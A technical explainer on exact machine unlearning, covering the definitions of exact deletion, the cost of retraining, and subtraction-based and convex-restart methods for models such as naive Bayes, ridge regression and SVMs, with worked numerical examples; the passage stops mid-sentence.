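# Exact machine unlearning by retraining from scratch: the assumptions it rests on and why it does not scale

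## What it means for a model to forget a record exactly

Machine unlearning removes a record's influence from a model that was trained on it. Exact unlearning, the strictest form, requires the updated model to be what training would have produced if the record had never been in the dataset. Retraining from scratch without the record meets that standard but requires a full training run, and most researchers working on exact unlearning look for ways to get the same result with less computation.

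Deletion requests can be quite ordinary. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduce an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, a British research collection with genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. According to the email, some participants had asked that researchers stop using their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

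UK Biobank offers people who withdraw three options. Under the strictest, "No further use", it destroys all the information and samples they provided. Since April 2026, the operator of its research platform has enforced withdrawals by blocking a researcher's access to the files and database that contain the person's data until the researcher completes an update. The procedure in UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* has no step for models trained on the old files.

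European law does not fill that gap by itself. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. The right has five exceptions, including one for scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, surveyed 764 organisations for its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) and found that some had trouble working out when the right applies.

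The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) leaves regulators to decide case by case whether a trained model contains personal data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order the developer to erase part of the dataset or, in some cases, the whole dataset or the model, and may consider that retraining could repair the fault. CNIL, the French regulator, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* that disproportionate cost and complexity can be taken into account when someone exercises these rights against a model. UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2018), told participants in *Information about the new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* that their data are no longer legally personal data once stripped of identifiers and passed to researchers. Article 17 therefore gives a reason to want deletion from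 models but no technical test of whether deletion has happened, so computer scientists had to write one.

### What training leaves behind

A model is a function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. It might take a patient's measurements and return a probability of disease. Training, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define it, is the search for parameters that minimise error on a finite dataset. The measure of error is the loss. For parameters $\theta$ and records $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is typically an average,

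$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on a single record. Neural networks carry out the search by some version of gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the procedure picks a starting point, takes a small step the opposite way and repeats:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

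with $\eta$ setting the size of the step.

Deleting a record from a dataset does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Suppose the dataset is the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the model is a single parameter, and the loss on each record is its squared distance from that parameter. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 5. Starting from 0 with $\eta = 0.25$, gradient descent moves the parameter to 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375, and converges to 5. Deleting the 9 after training leaves the parameter at 5, whereas training on 2 and 4 alone would have ended at 3.

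The 9 also changed the effect of the other records. After the first step the parameter was 2.5, so the record 2 lowered it on the second step. Without the 9, the parameter would have been 1.5 after the first step, and the same record would have raised it. That difference carries into every later step. We can correct an average afterward with arithmetic, but a large neural network has no comparable formula.

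A record can influence a model before gradient descent begins. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), which coined the term "machine unlearning", examines Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Zozzle first selects the features that best separate malicious programs from harmless ones, then fits a classifier to those features, so a sample may have influenced both the choice of features and the fit. Cao and Yang call this whole chain of derived data the sample's "lineage".

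The learning algorithm $A$ has to mean the complete procedure that turns a dataset into a model, including its random choices. $A(D)$ is its output on the dataset $D$. The forget set $F$ contains the records to delete, and the retained data $D \setminus F$ are the remaining records.

### Three meanings of "the same as retrained"

If $A$ were deterministic, forgetting $F$ exactly would mean that the updated model equals $A(D \setminus F)$. But a neural network usually starts from random weights and processes its training records in random order, so two runs on identical data finish with slightly different weights. Retraining therefore has a range of possible outcomes, and there is more than one way to define what it means for the updated model to match that range.

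Cao and Yang set the weakest requirement. They call unlearning complete if the updated system makes the same prediction as a retrained one on every possible input. If the algorithm is randomised, the updated system need only match one of the systems that retraining could have produced. In practice, they measured the share of test inputs on which the two systems agreed, which was 100% for three of the four systems they studied and 99.4% for the fourth, a spam filter.

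This leaves a loophole. Suppose retraining yields model U 99 times in 100 and model V once. A shortcut that always returns V passes the test, although anyone who saw it return V repeatedly would suspect that it wasn't retraining. Worse, if the shortcut returned V only when the deleted record was of a certain kind, V would reveal something about that record.

Ginart and colleagues close the loophole by comparing the odds. Let $R_A$ be a procedure that receives the dataset, the trained model and the index $i$ of the record to delete. It counts as a data deletion operation if, for every dataset $D$ and every $i$,

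$$R_A(D, A(D), i) \;=_d\; A(D_{-i}),$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the dataset without record $i$ and $=_d$ means "equal in distribution". In words: either train on everything and then apply the deletion procedure to record $i$, or leave record $i$ out and train from the start. Whatever set of models one names, the chance of ending up in it is the same both ways. In the example above, the shortcut now has to return U 99 times in 100 and V once, whatever the deleted record contained. For several records at once, $F$ takes the place of $i$ and $D \setminus F$ the place of $D_{-i}$. This equality is the usual meaning of exact unlearning; researchers who settle for a small, bounded difference between the two sides work with probabilistic guarantees instead.

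Ginart and colleagues count any extra data that the algorithm saves to speed up later deletions as part of the model, so a stored intermediate result that still depends on the record can break the equality even when the predictions no longer depend on it. Their basic definition assumes that people choose which records to delete without reference to the trained model. For adaptive deletion requests, where the choice depends on models already published, they add a "robust" version in which the equality must hold even when an adversary who knows $A(D)$ chooses the deletions.

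The strongest notion of exact forgetting requires the unlearned model to match the retrained model bit for bit. This assumes that the random seed, the order of the records and every other setting are fixed, so that retraining on the retained data has only one outcome. Liu (2024) touches on this notion in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, saying that exactly unlearned and retrained models can be "exactly the same under fixed randomness". Methods that replay a recorded training run without the deleted records are meant to produce this match.

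Bit-for-bit equality implies equality in distribution, provided it holds for every seed and the seeds occur as often as they would in fresh training. The converse is false, because two retrainings without the record satisfy Ginart's definition but may differ in nearly every weight if their seeds differ. Equality in distribution in turn implies Cao and Yang's condition, because a model drawn from the retraining distribution is, with probability one, a model that retraining could have produced.

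No one can tell from a single set of weights whether deletion took place. Liu gives the example of fitting a straight line to points that already lie exactly on one. Removing a point does not move the fitted line, so the old model and the correctly unlearned model are identical. Exactness is therefore a property of the procedure, and an outsider who sees only the weights has to trust the operator's claim that it was carried out.

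Nor does any of these notions require the model to fail on the deleted record. Triantafillou and colleagues make the point with a memorisation score from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. For a record with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D_{-i})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained with the record predicts its label, and the second is the same probability for a model trained without it. A picture of a cat mislabelled as a chair scores high, because a model would answer "chair" only if it had trained on that picture. A typical, correctly labelled picture of a cat scores close to zero, because the model can learn the same thing from the other cat pictures, so exact deletion hardly changes its answer. Exact deletion removes what the record itself added and leaves whatever the retained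 data support. Triantafillou and colleagues prefer to call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour.

### Why the whole problem is cost

Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies Ginart's definition. Let $R_A$ discard the old model and run $A$ on $D_{-i}$ with fresh randomness. Its output is $A(D_{-i})$, so the two sides of the equation are identical. This works for every learning algorithm, as long as the operator knows which records to remove and reruns every stage that used them.

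The remaining problem is how long retraining takes. Cao and Yang report that retraining Zozzle to forget one polluted sample took more than a day, during which the detector remained vulnerable to the pollution attack. In 2019, Ginart and colleagues wrote that large-scale algorithms took weeks to train.

The definition compares the result only with the output of the same algorithm $A$, so a designer can choose an $A$ that makes deletion easy. An algorithm that ignored its data and always returned the same model would support instant, perfect deletion, but the model would be useless. Fast exact methods generally use an algorithm chosen with deletion in mind, accepting a more restricted model in return for faster updates. A proof that such a method is exact does not show that the restricted model performs well.

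There is also a floor under the cost. Suppose a model learns from $n$ records and then $m$ deletion requests arrive one at a time, with a clean model due after each. Ginart and colleagues assume that a learning algorithm must process every record at least once, so the original training takes at least $cn$ operations for some constant $c$. Each deletion takes at least some constant amount of work $c'$, if only to register the request. Dividing the total by the number of requests gives

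$$\frac{cn + c'm}{m} = c\,\frac{n}{m} + c',$$

so the average cost per request is at least of order $n/m$, or $\Omega(n/m)$ in the usual notation. Most of that is the original training, spread over the requests. Once someone has paid for the training, a single deletion may cost next to nothing.

Collins wrote in 2018 that fewer than 800 of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants had withdrawn and asked for full deletion in the ten years since joining. If $m = 800$, one model is trained on everybody, and each read of a record counts as one operation, the floor is 500,000 / 800 = 625 reads per request. Retraining after every request takes about 500,000 reads each time, 800 times the floor.

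A single retraining at the end, with all 800 people removed together, would bring the average down to (500,000 + 499,200) / 800 = 1,249 reads, about twice the floor. Prompt deletion therefore accounts for most of the reads, but in a batch the first person to withdraw has to wait for the last. Liu suggests that model providers could still collect requests and satisfy them in a yearly retraining, with policymakers setting the deadline.

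The lower bound does not apply to methods that postpone computation until prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the records and searches them for similar cases when it makes a prediction, so deleting a stored record updates the model immediately.

### Deletion is not privacy

An algorithm can support perfect deletion without protecting anyone's privacy. Ginart and colleagues observe that even an operation that outputs the entire dataset in the clear could qualify. Let $A(D) = D$, so that the "model" is a public copy of the records. Deleting record $i$ then means removing its row and publishing the rest, which gives exactly $A(D_{-i})$ and takes almost no computation. Yet everyone still in the dataset is fully exposed, and the person who left is hardly better off, since any reader who kept the earlier copy can compare the two and find the missing row.

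Differential privacy does not guarantee exact deletion either. It is the standard mathematical definition of privacy, and it limits how much any one record can change the probability of any output. Algorithms usually satisfy it by adding random noise. The resulting model reveals little about any one person but generally still depends slightly on each person's record, so an operator who leaves it unchanged after a deletion request has not met Ginart's equality.

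Ginart and colleagues explain the difference between deletion and privacy by supposing that computing power were unlimited. Deletion would no longer be a problem, because anyone could retrain the model after each request. Privacy would be as hard as before, because its limits concern how much a published result reveals about the people in the data, which faster computation does not change.

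## Models built from sums, where a record can be subtracted

The mean of 2, 4 and 9 can be computed from their total, 15, and their count, 3. To delete the 9, an operator who has kept both the total and the count subtracts 9 from the first and 1 from the second, then divides 6 by 2. The result, 3, is the mean of the remaining numbers, which the operator didn't need to look at. Cao and Yang extended this method to any model that can be computed from a short list of totals alone.

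### The summation form

The idea came from parallel computing. In *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore*, Chu, Kim and colleagues wanted to spread training over several processors. If an algorithm needs only totals over the records, each processor can add up its own share and a last step can combine the results. They called this way of writing an algorithm its "summation form" and wrote ten common algorithms in it. The form follows Kearns's statistical query model, a theoretical setting in which the learner submits a function of a record and receives an estimate of that function's average over the data, without ever seeing an individual record.

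Cao and Yang saw that the same totals make deletion easy. Suppose a learner asks for $m$ totals,

$$G_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_k(x_i), \qquad k = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $x_i$ is a record with its label, and the functions $g_1, \dots, g_m$ are fixed before training starts. The model is $\mathrm{Learn}(G_1, \dots, G_m)$, where the procedure $\mathrm{Learn}$ has no other access to the data. The operator stores the totals beside the model. To delete record $x_p$, the operator replaces each $G_k$ by $G_k - g_k(x_p)$ and runs $\mathrm{Learn}$ on the new totals.

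The proof of exactness takes one line:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_k(x_i) - g_k(x_p) = \sum_{i \neq p} g_k(x_i).$$

The right-hand side is the total that retraining would compute from the retained data. $\mathrm{Learn}$ therefore receives the same inputs as in retraining and returns the same model. If $\mathrm{Learn}$ is randomized, running it with fresh randomness gives the same distribution of models as retraining. The stored totals also equal those that retraining would store, so the saved state keeps no trace of the deleted record.

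Whole-number counts subtract exactly, but computers may round decimal numbers, so adding a value and later subtracting it can leave a small error in the last digits. In the recommender system that Cao and Yang tested, rounding caused differences of less than one millionth.

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, needs nothing but counts. For each label it multiplies the share of records with that label by the share of those records that have each observed feature, and it picks the label with the highest product. Suppose the training data are ten scripts, four malicious and six harmless. Feature A occurs in three of the malicious scripts and two of the harmless ones. Feature B occurs in two of the malicious scripts and three of the harmless ones. A new script with both features scores

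$$\text{malicious: } \tfrac{4}{10}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{4} = 0.150, \qquad \text{harmless: } \tfrac{6}{10}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6} = 0.100,$$

so the classifier calls it malicious. Now delete a malicious training script that had both features. Four counts fall by one: all scripts, malicious scripts, malicious scripts with A and malicious scripts with B. The scores become

$$\text{malicious: } \tfrac{3}{9}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.074, \qquad \text{harmless: } \tfrac{6}{9}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{6} \approx 0.111,$$

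and the verdict changes to harmless. Anyone who counted the nine remaining scripts from scratch would get the same fractions.

Every count that included the record has to change, and it is easy to miss one. In their naive Bayes example, Cao and Yang update a label's share to $(N_L - 1)/N$, although only $N - 1$ records remain.

Stored totals can also be used to update steps before the classifier, such as feature selection. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, chooses its features with a chi-squared test, which scores each feature using four counts of malicious and harmless samples with and without it. Cao and Yang stored these counts for every feature, including those the test rejected. After a deletion, they update the counts, rescore the features and select again, so a previously rejected feature can enter the model.

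### Ridge regression and rank-one updates

Ridge regression fits a linear formula to numerical data and adds a penalty that keeps the weights small. With one feature $x$, a target $y$ and a penalty $\lambda$, it chooses the weight $w$ that minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

For the records (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7) with $\lambda = 1$, the lower sum is 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15 and the upper sum is 2 + 6 + 21 = 29, so $w = 29/15 \approx 1.933$. Deleting (3, 7) subtracts 9 from the lower sum and 21 from the upper sum. That leaves 6 and 8, so $w = 8/6 \approx 1.333$. Retraining on (1, 2) and (2, 3) gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and 2 + 6 = 8, so the weight is the same.

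With $d$ features, each $x_i$ is a column of $d$ numbers and the lower sum becomes a $d \times d$ matrix:

$$A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad b = \sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad w = A^{-1} b.$$

Deleting a record $(x, y)$ turns $A$ into $A - x x^\top$ and $b$ into $b - xy$. The subtraction is cheap, but inverting the new matrix from the beginning takes of order $d^3$ operations. The Sherman–Morrison formula avoids that by correcting the old inverse:

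$$(A - x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} + \frac{A^{-1} x\, x^\top A^{-1}}{1 - x^\top A^{-1} x}.$$

This is a rank-one update, because $x x^\top$ is built from a single column. The largest steps are multiplying a matrix by a column and a column by a row, so the update takes on the order of $d^2$ operations, however many records remain. In the one-feature example, $A^{-1} = 1/15$ and $x = 3$, so the formula gives $1/15 + (9/225)/(1 - 9/15) = 1/6$. Multiplying by 8 again gives 1.333.

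Schelter (2020), in *Amnesia*, timed a version that stores a factorisation of the matrix instead of its inverse. Its update also takes on the order of $d^2$ operations, while retraining on $n$ records takes on the order of $nd^2$. Deletion was ten to a hundred times faster than retraining on datasets of 506 and 20,640 records, and more than a thousand times faster on one with 463,715 records and 90 features. The update needs only the stored state and the record being deleted, so an operator can run it on the machine that serves predictions, which often has no access to the training data. However, the operator must update the model before erasing the record, because the subtraction uses it.

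The rank-one update is exact if the penalty $\lambda$ was chosen without using the data. Schelter notes that practitioners typically choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts held-out records best. That selection is part of the learning algorithm $A$, and the deleted record influenced it, so the operator would have to repeat it too for the unlearning to be exact. Schelter instead assumes that losing one user's data would not call for a different value.

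Nearest-neighbour methods, which Ginart and colleagues class as "lazy", don't need totals, because the only update required is to delete the stored record. Schelter tested a faster variant that files each record in 20 hash tables, so that a search checks only records likely to be close. Random numbers drawn independently of the data decide where each record goes, so removing one from all 20 tables doesn't move the others. Removing a record took less than a thousandth of the time needed to rebuild the tables. The drawbacks are slower predictions and a model that contains a copy of everyone's data.

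### Four systems under test

Cao and Yang tried their approach on four existing systems. They first attacked each system to show why its operator might want to delete data, then compared deletion with retraining. Supporting deletion required 21 to 302 new lines of code per system. The timings below are for removing one record from the largest dataset they had for each system.

| System | Retraining | Deletion | Speed-up | Same predictions |
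|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zozzle (malicious JavaScript) | 1 day 2 hours | 987 ms | about 95,000 | 100% |
| LensKit (recommendations) | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 6.57 | 100% |
| Spam filter for social networks | 30 min | 21.5 ms | about 84,000 | 99.4% |
| PJScan (malicious PDFs) | 157 ms | 156 ms | about 1 | 100% |

Zozzle fits the method best because both its stages use counts. Its code is closed, so the test used an independent reimplementation, trained on scripts from 10,000 popular websites and 142,350 malware samples from the Chinese company Huawei. The attack added malware samples containing five features that no harmless script had. The detector learned to rely on those features, and the share of real malware it caught fell from 93.1% to 37.8%. Subtracting the polluted samples restored the original features, probabilities and detection rate. Subtraction takes longer with each sample removed,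 so retraining is faster once the forget set exceeds 63% of the training data.

LensKit recommends films by computing how similarly users rate each pair of them. The formula involves averages over users and over films, and Cao and Yang had to expand it by hand into sums they could update. Their analysis predicted a speed-up proportional to the number of users, which was 72,000 in the largest test. The measured speed-up was much smaller because most users rate only a few films, so retraining involves adding far fewer terms than the analysis assumed.

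The attack on LensKit infers a user's new rating by comparing the film similarities before and after the rating was added. Once Cao and Yang had deleted the rating, the similarities returned to their earlier values, and the attack found nothing. However, an observer who sees the system both before and after a deletion may still be able to infer what was deleted. In the ridge example, the sums fell from 15 to 6 and from 29 to 8. Anyone who knows that $x$ is positive can recover the deleted record (3, 7) from the differences, 9 and 21.

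Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, accept this risk to the person who leaves and ask what a deletion reveals about everyone else. An observer who knows the old sum and the deleted value can already calculate the new sum, so seeing it reveals nothing more about the remaining people. A new median can reveal another person's value. The median of 2, 4 and 9 is 4. If the owner of the 9 leaves, the median becomes 2 under the paper's convention for even-sized datasets, and that is the value of someone who stayed.

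The spam filter is the one system that Cao and Yang could not put into summation form. It groups Facebook posts into clusters and trains a decision tree on the clusters' features. To make it "forget" the polluted posts, Cao and Yang switched to a tree-building algorithm that accepts new data and fed the posts in again with the opposite labels. The detection rate recovered from 17.6% to 98.5%, against 99.1% before the attack. This is still not exact unlearning, because the method adds counterexamples and leaves the original records' influence in place.

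PJScan had only 65 malicious PDF files, half of them for training, and starting and closing the program took up most of the running time. The learning step itself fell from 42 rounds of computation to an average of 2.4. But PJScan learns in repeated rounds, so Cao and Yang restarted it from the old solution, which is exact only when the restarted run and a fresh one reach the same solution.

### When the questions depend on earlier answers

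Subtraction is exact if the model depends on the data only through the totals $G_1, \dots, G_m$ and the functions $g_k$ are fixed before the learner receives any answer. It is fast if $m$ is small. Without a limit on $m$, any model could be written in this form by defining a separate count for every possible record. The counts would then be the dataset itself, and running $\mathrm{Learn}$ on them would be ordinary retraining.

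"Fixed in advance" also means that the deletable records must not have shaped the functions. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts inputs into bins, using features from a frozen encoder, and stores the sums and counts of prediction errors in each bin. Deleting a record means subtracting from a few bins, but the system first needs data to decide where the bins lie. In the stricter version, a random half per cent of the records determines the bins and trains a small base model. Deleting one of these records requires a complete rebuild, but any other record can be subtracted.

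A looser version lets every input influence the bins and usually predicts better. It can delete a record's label exactly, but the record's input still influences the bins after deletion. Accuracy also depends on the task. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, the system was 15.6 percentage points less accurate than a method that retrains separate sub-models.

*Interaction is necessary for distributed learning with privacy or communication constraints* (2019) studies learning from people who each add privacy noise to their own answers. It proves that a learner with all its questions fixed in advance needs exponentially many records to find a linear boundary between two classes, even when a clear margin $\gamma$ separates them. With about $1/\gamma^2$ rounds of questions, a polynomial number of records is enough. The bound does not apply to least-squares regression, because a few simple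 sums determine its solution. The theorem does not apply directly to Cao and Yang's totals, because they contain no noise, but its proof rests on a general weakness of statistical queries chosen in advance.

Gradient descent uses follow-up questions at every step. Its gradient is a sum over records, and Chu and colleagues did put the training of a small neural network into summation form so that several processors could share each step. The total needed at step $t$ is

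$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_i),$$

and the function inside the sum contains $\theta_t$, the result of all the earlier steps. Deleting a record changes $\theta_1$, the parameters after the first step. Every later total then has to be taken at a different point, and the stored totals answer questions that retraining would never have asked.

The effect appears in the earlier run of gradient descent on 2, 4 and 9, with $\eta = 0.25$. Suppose an operator stores the gradient total from each step of the original run, subtracts the 9's contribution from each total and applies the corrected steps. At the second step of the original run, the parameter was 2.5 and the gradient total was −15. The 9 contributed −13, so −2 remains, an average of −1 over two records, and the parameter rises by 0.25. When the model is retrained without the 9, the parameter at the second step is 1.5, the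 average gradient is −3 and the parameter rises by 0.75.

| After step | Original run | Retraining without the 9 | Subtracting from stored totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 4.375 | 2.625 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 4.6875 | 2.8125 | 0.6875 |

Retraining converges to 3, but the subtracted version moves away from 3, eventually by almost 1 per step, because the gradients of 2 and 4 were taken near 5, where both pull the parameter down. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, note more generally that when later questions depend on earlier ones, this approach is no longer guaranteed to converge, and its error is bounded only for models that train in a few iterations.

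For this loss, the summed gradient at any $\theta$ is $2(n\theta - \sum_i x_i)$, so gradient descent needs only the count and the total of the records. Ridge regression works for the same reason. But in a neural network, a record's gradient depends on the weights through layers of nonlinear functions, and no one has found a short list of totals that yields the summed gradient at every setting of the weights.

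The immediate obstacle to subtracting a record from the stored steps is that each question depends on the answers before it. Subtraction fails in the example above even though the loss there is convex, meaning that it has a single valley. *PRUNE* (2025), which proposes a way to delete data by patching a trained network, instead attributes the summation approach's failure on neural networks to their non-convex loss, which can have several separate valleys. Non-convexity does matter when an operator restarts training from the old solution, because the restarted run may settle in a different valley from a fresh one.

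Schelter describes the obstacle as a dense graph of dependencies, in which each intermediate model depends on every record with a non-zero gradient and on every earlier model. Some later methods work through that graph in order. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (2023) presents one that subtracts the record from each step's noisy answer and, if a random test shows that the answer must change, reruns all later steps. If the change comes early, the deletion takes almost as much computation as retraining.

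## Losses with a single minimum, and what fails without one

An operator can ignore the steps of a training run if every possible run ends at the same model. For example, gradient descent on the numbers 2 and 4 converges to 3 whether it starts from 0 or from 5, the mean of 2, 4 and 9. The operator can therefore delete the 9 by dropping it from the data and continuing training from the old model. This works because the loss on 2 and 4 has only one minimum.

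### Why one minimum makes a restart exact

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The graph of a convex loss is a single valley, but its floor may be flat, with many equally low points. A strongly convex loss has no flat floor, because its graph curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. In the definition that Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, use, a loss $h$ is $m$-strongly convex if, for any two settings of the parameters $u$ and $v$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

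$$\big[\,t\,h(u) + (1-t)\,h(v)\,\big] - h\big(tu + (1-t)v\big) \;\ge\; \frac{m}{2}\,t(1-t)\,\|u - v\|^2.$$

The left side is how far the graph lies below the straight line. Setting $m = 0$ gives ordinary convexity. If $m$ is positive, the graph must lie below the line by at least an amount that grows with the square of the distance between the two points.

Now suppose that a strongly convex loss had two different minima, $u$ and $v$, both with the lowest possible value $h^*$. Halfway between them, at $t = 1/2$, the definition gives

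$$h\!\left(\frac{u + v}{2}\right) \;\le\; h^* - \frac{m}{8}\,\|u - v\|^2 \;<\; h^*.$$

If the loss had two minima, the midpoint between them would have a loss below the lowest possible value, which is impossible. So there is at most one minimum, and there is at least one because the loss rises without limit in every direction.

If the loss on each record is strongly convex, the average loss over the retained data is too, so it has a single minimum that depends only on those data. Any solver that runs to convergence reaches that minimum, whatever its starting point, random seed or order of records. Restarting from the old model therefore gives the same result as retraining from scratch, so it satisfies the equality in distribution that Ginart and colleagues require.

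The restart is also quick, because the old minimum is usually close to the new one. Neel and colleagues prove that adding or removing one record moves the minimum by at most $2L/(mn)$, where $n$ is the number of records and $L$ bounds the slope of the loss on any one record. With ten times as many records, the bound is ten times smaller.

Some common losses are convex but not strongly convex. Adding a penalty of $\frac{m}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ makes them strongly convex, as the $\lambda$ term does in ridge regression. However, a larger penalty moves the minimum further from that of the original loss.

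Without a penalty, restarting from the trained weights can fail even on a convex loss. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, demonstrate this for linear regression with more weights than records. In a two-weight example, the prediction is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and the two records have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with target 1. Training from (0, 0) ends at the weights (1, 1). Once the operator deletes the second record, the remaining loss is $(\theta_1 - 1)^2$, which doesn't depend on $\theta_2$. Its slope at (1, 1) is zero, so a restart stays there and $\theta_2$ still equals the deleted target. Retraining from (0, 0) would have ended at (1, 0).

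The linear case still has an exact shortcut. Gradient descent from zero always ends at the weights with the smallest norm that fit the data. Block and colleagues show that projecting the old weights onto the span of the retained inputs gives those weights for the retained data. In the example, the projection of (1, 1) is (1, 0).

### Deleting a record from a support vector machine

Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, described an exact deletion method for a convex problem, and called it "unlearning", years before Cao and Yang's paper. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on either side. It gives a new input $x$ the score

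$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b,$$

and the sign of the score decides the class. Here $y_j$ is the label of record $j$, either +1 or −1. The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are, and $b$ is an offset. Training gives each record a coefficient $\alpha_j$ between 0 and a ceiling $C$ by minimising a convex quadratic function.

At the minimum, the coefficients of the two classes have equal totals, and every record satisfies one line of this table:

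| Coefficient | Condition on the score | Position of the record |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_i = 0$ | $y_i f(x_i) \ge 1$ | on the correct side, at or beyond the edge of the margin |
| $0 < \alpha_i < C$ | $y_i f(x_i) = 1$ | exactly on the edge of the margin |
| $\alpha_i = C$ | $y_i f(x_i) \le 1$ | at the edge, inside the margin or on the wrong side |

These are the Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Because the problem is convex, any coefficients that satisfy them are optimal. If the matrix of kernel values is positive definite, as Cauwenberghs and Poggio assume, the objective is strongly convex and only one set of coefficients is optimal.

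A record whose coefficient is zero has no effect on the score, so the operator can remove it. For any other record $c$, the algorithm lowers $\alpha_c$ towards zero. That alone would break the conditions for other records, so at the same time it adjusts $b$ and the coefficients of the records on the edge of the margin just enough to keep those records on the edge. The adjustments are proportional to the change in $\alpha_c$, and the algorithm calculates the proportions from a stored inverse matrix.

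The proportions hold until another record has to change category, for instance because its coefficient has fallen to zero or the margin has widened to reach it. The algorithm then moves that record to its new category, corrects the inverse matrix and continues. When $\alpha_c$ reaches zero, record $c$ contributes nothing to the score and every other record still satisfies its condition. The coefficients are therefore optimal for the retained data, so retraining would find the same ones.

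A small example illustrates the procedure with three records on a line, a negative one at 0 and positive ones at 2 and 4. We use $K(x, z) = xz$ and $C = 1$, and delete the record at 2.

| Coefficient of the record at 2 | at 0 | at 4 | Score $f(x)$ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $x - 1$ | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | $0.5x - 1$ | 2 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | $0.5x - 1$ | 2 |

At first the record at 4 lies well outside the margin. As the coefficient of the record at 2 falls, the score becomes flatter, and when the coefficient reaches 0.25, the record at 4 is on the edge of the margin. From then on, the coefficient of the record at 4 rises while that of the record at 2 falls to zero, and the boundary stays at 2, halfway between the records at 0 and 4. Retraining on those two records gives the same coefficients and the same boundary.

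Cauwenberghs and Poggio used the method for leave-one-out testing, which removes each record in turn and checks whether a model trained on the remaining data classifies it correctly. Their published procedure stops as soon as the model misclassifies the removed record, because that settles the test. An operator who wants to delete the record has to continue until its coefficient is zero.

Running the same steps in reverse adds a record. Cauwenberghs and Poggio report that models built this way were identical at convergence to those of other solvers, and took a similar time to train, on datasets of up to several thousand records. The main limitation is scale. The inverse matrix grows with the square of the number of records on the edge of the margin, and the operator also has to keep the other records because any of them may join the edge later. One variant discards records far outside the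 margin to save memory, but it may discard one that a later update needs.

### Restarting a learner that works in rounds

Cao and Yang proposed a restart for any algorithm that repeats a step until it converges. They take the final state of the old training run, subtract the deleted record's contribution from the totals behind that state, and check whether the result still meets the algorithm's stopping rule. If it doesn't, they run more rounds on the retained data until it does. Each new round computes its totals at the current parameters, so the restart avoids the error that comes from subtracting a record's contribution from stored gradient steps.

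This restart cut PJScan's training from 42 rounds to an average of 2.4. PJScan uses a one-class SVM, which learns from malicious files only and draws a sphere around them. When Cao and Yang polluted 28.2% of the training files with a repeated harmless command, the share of malicious files that PJScan caught fell from 81.5% to 46.2%, then returned to 81.5% after deletion. An SVM's training problem is convex, so if its minimum is unique and the solver converges, the restart must produce the same model as retraining. Equal detection rates on a few dozen files would, on their own, be weak evidence that the two models are the same.

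Cao and Yang say that the restart is also complete for k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into $k$ clusters. It starts from $k$ random centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats until nothing changes. Different starts can lead to different final clusters. Cao and Yang argue that the restart begins from a state that could have been chosen as a random start. Retraining could therefore begin from the same state, go through the same rounds and end with the same clusters.

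The argument is valid, but it proves only completeness in Cao and Yang's weak sense. A loss with two valleys shows how much that leaves open. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the loss on the retained data is $(w^2 - 1)^2$, and the deleted record adds $2w$. With the record, the slope is

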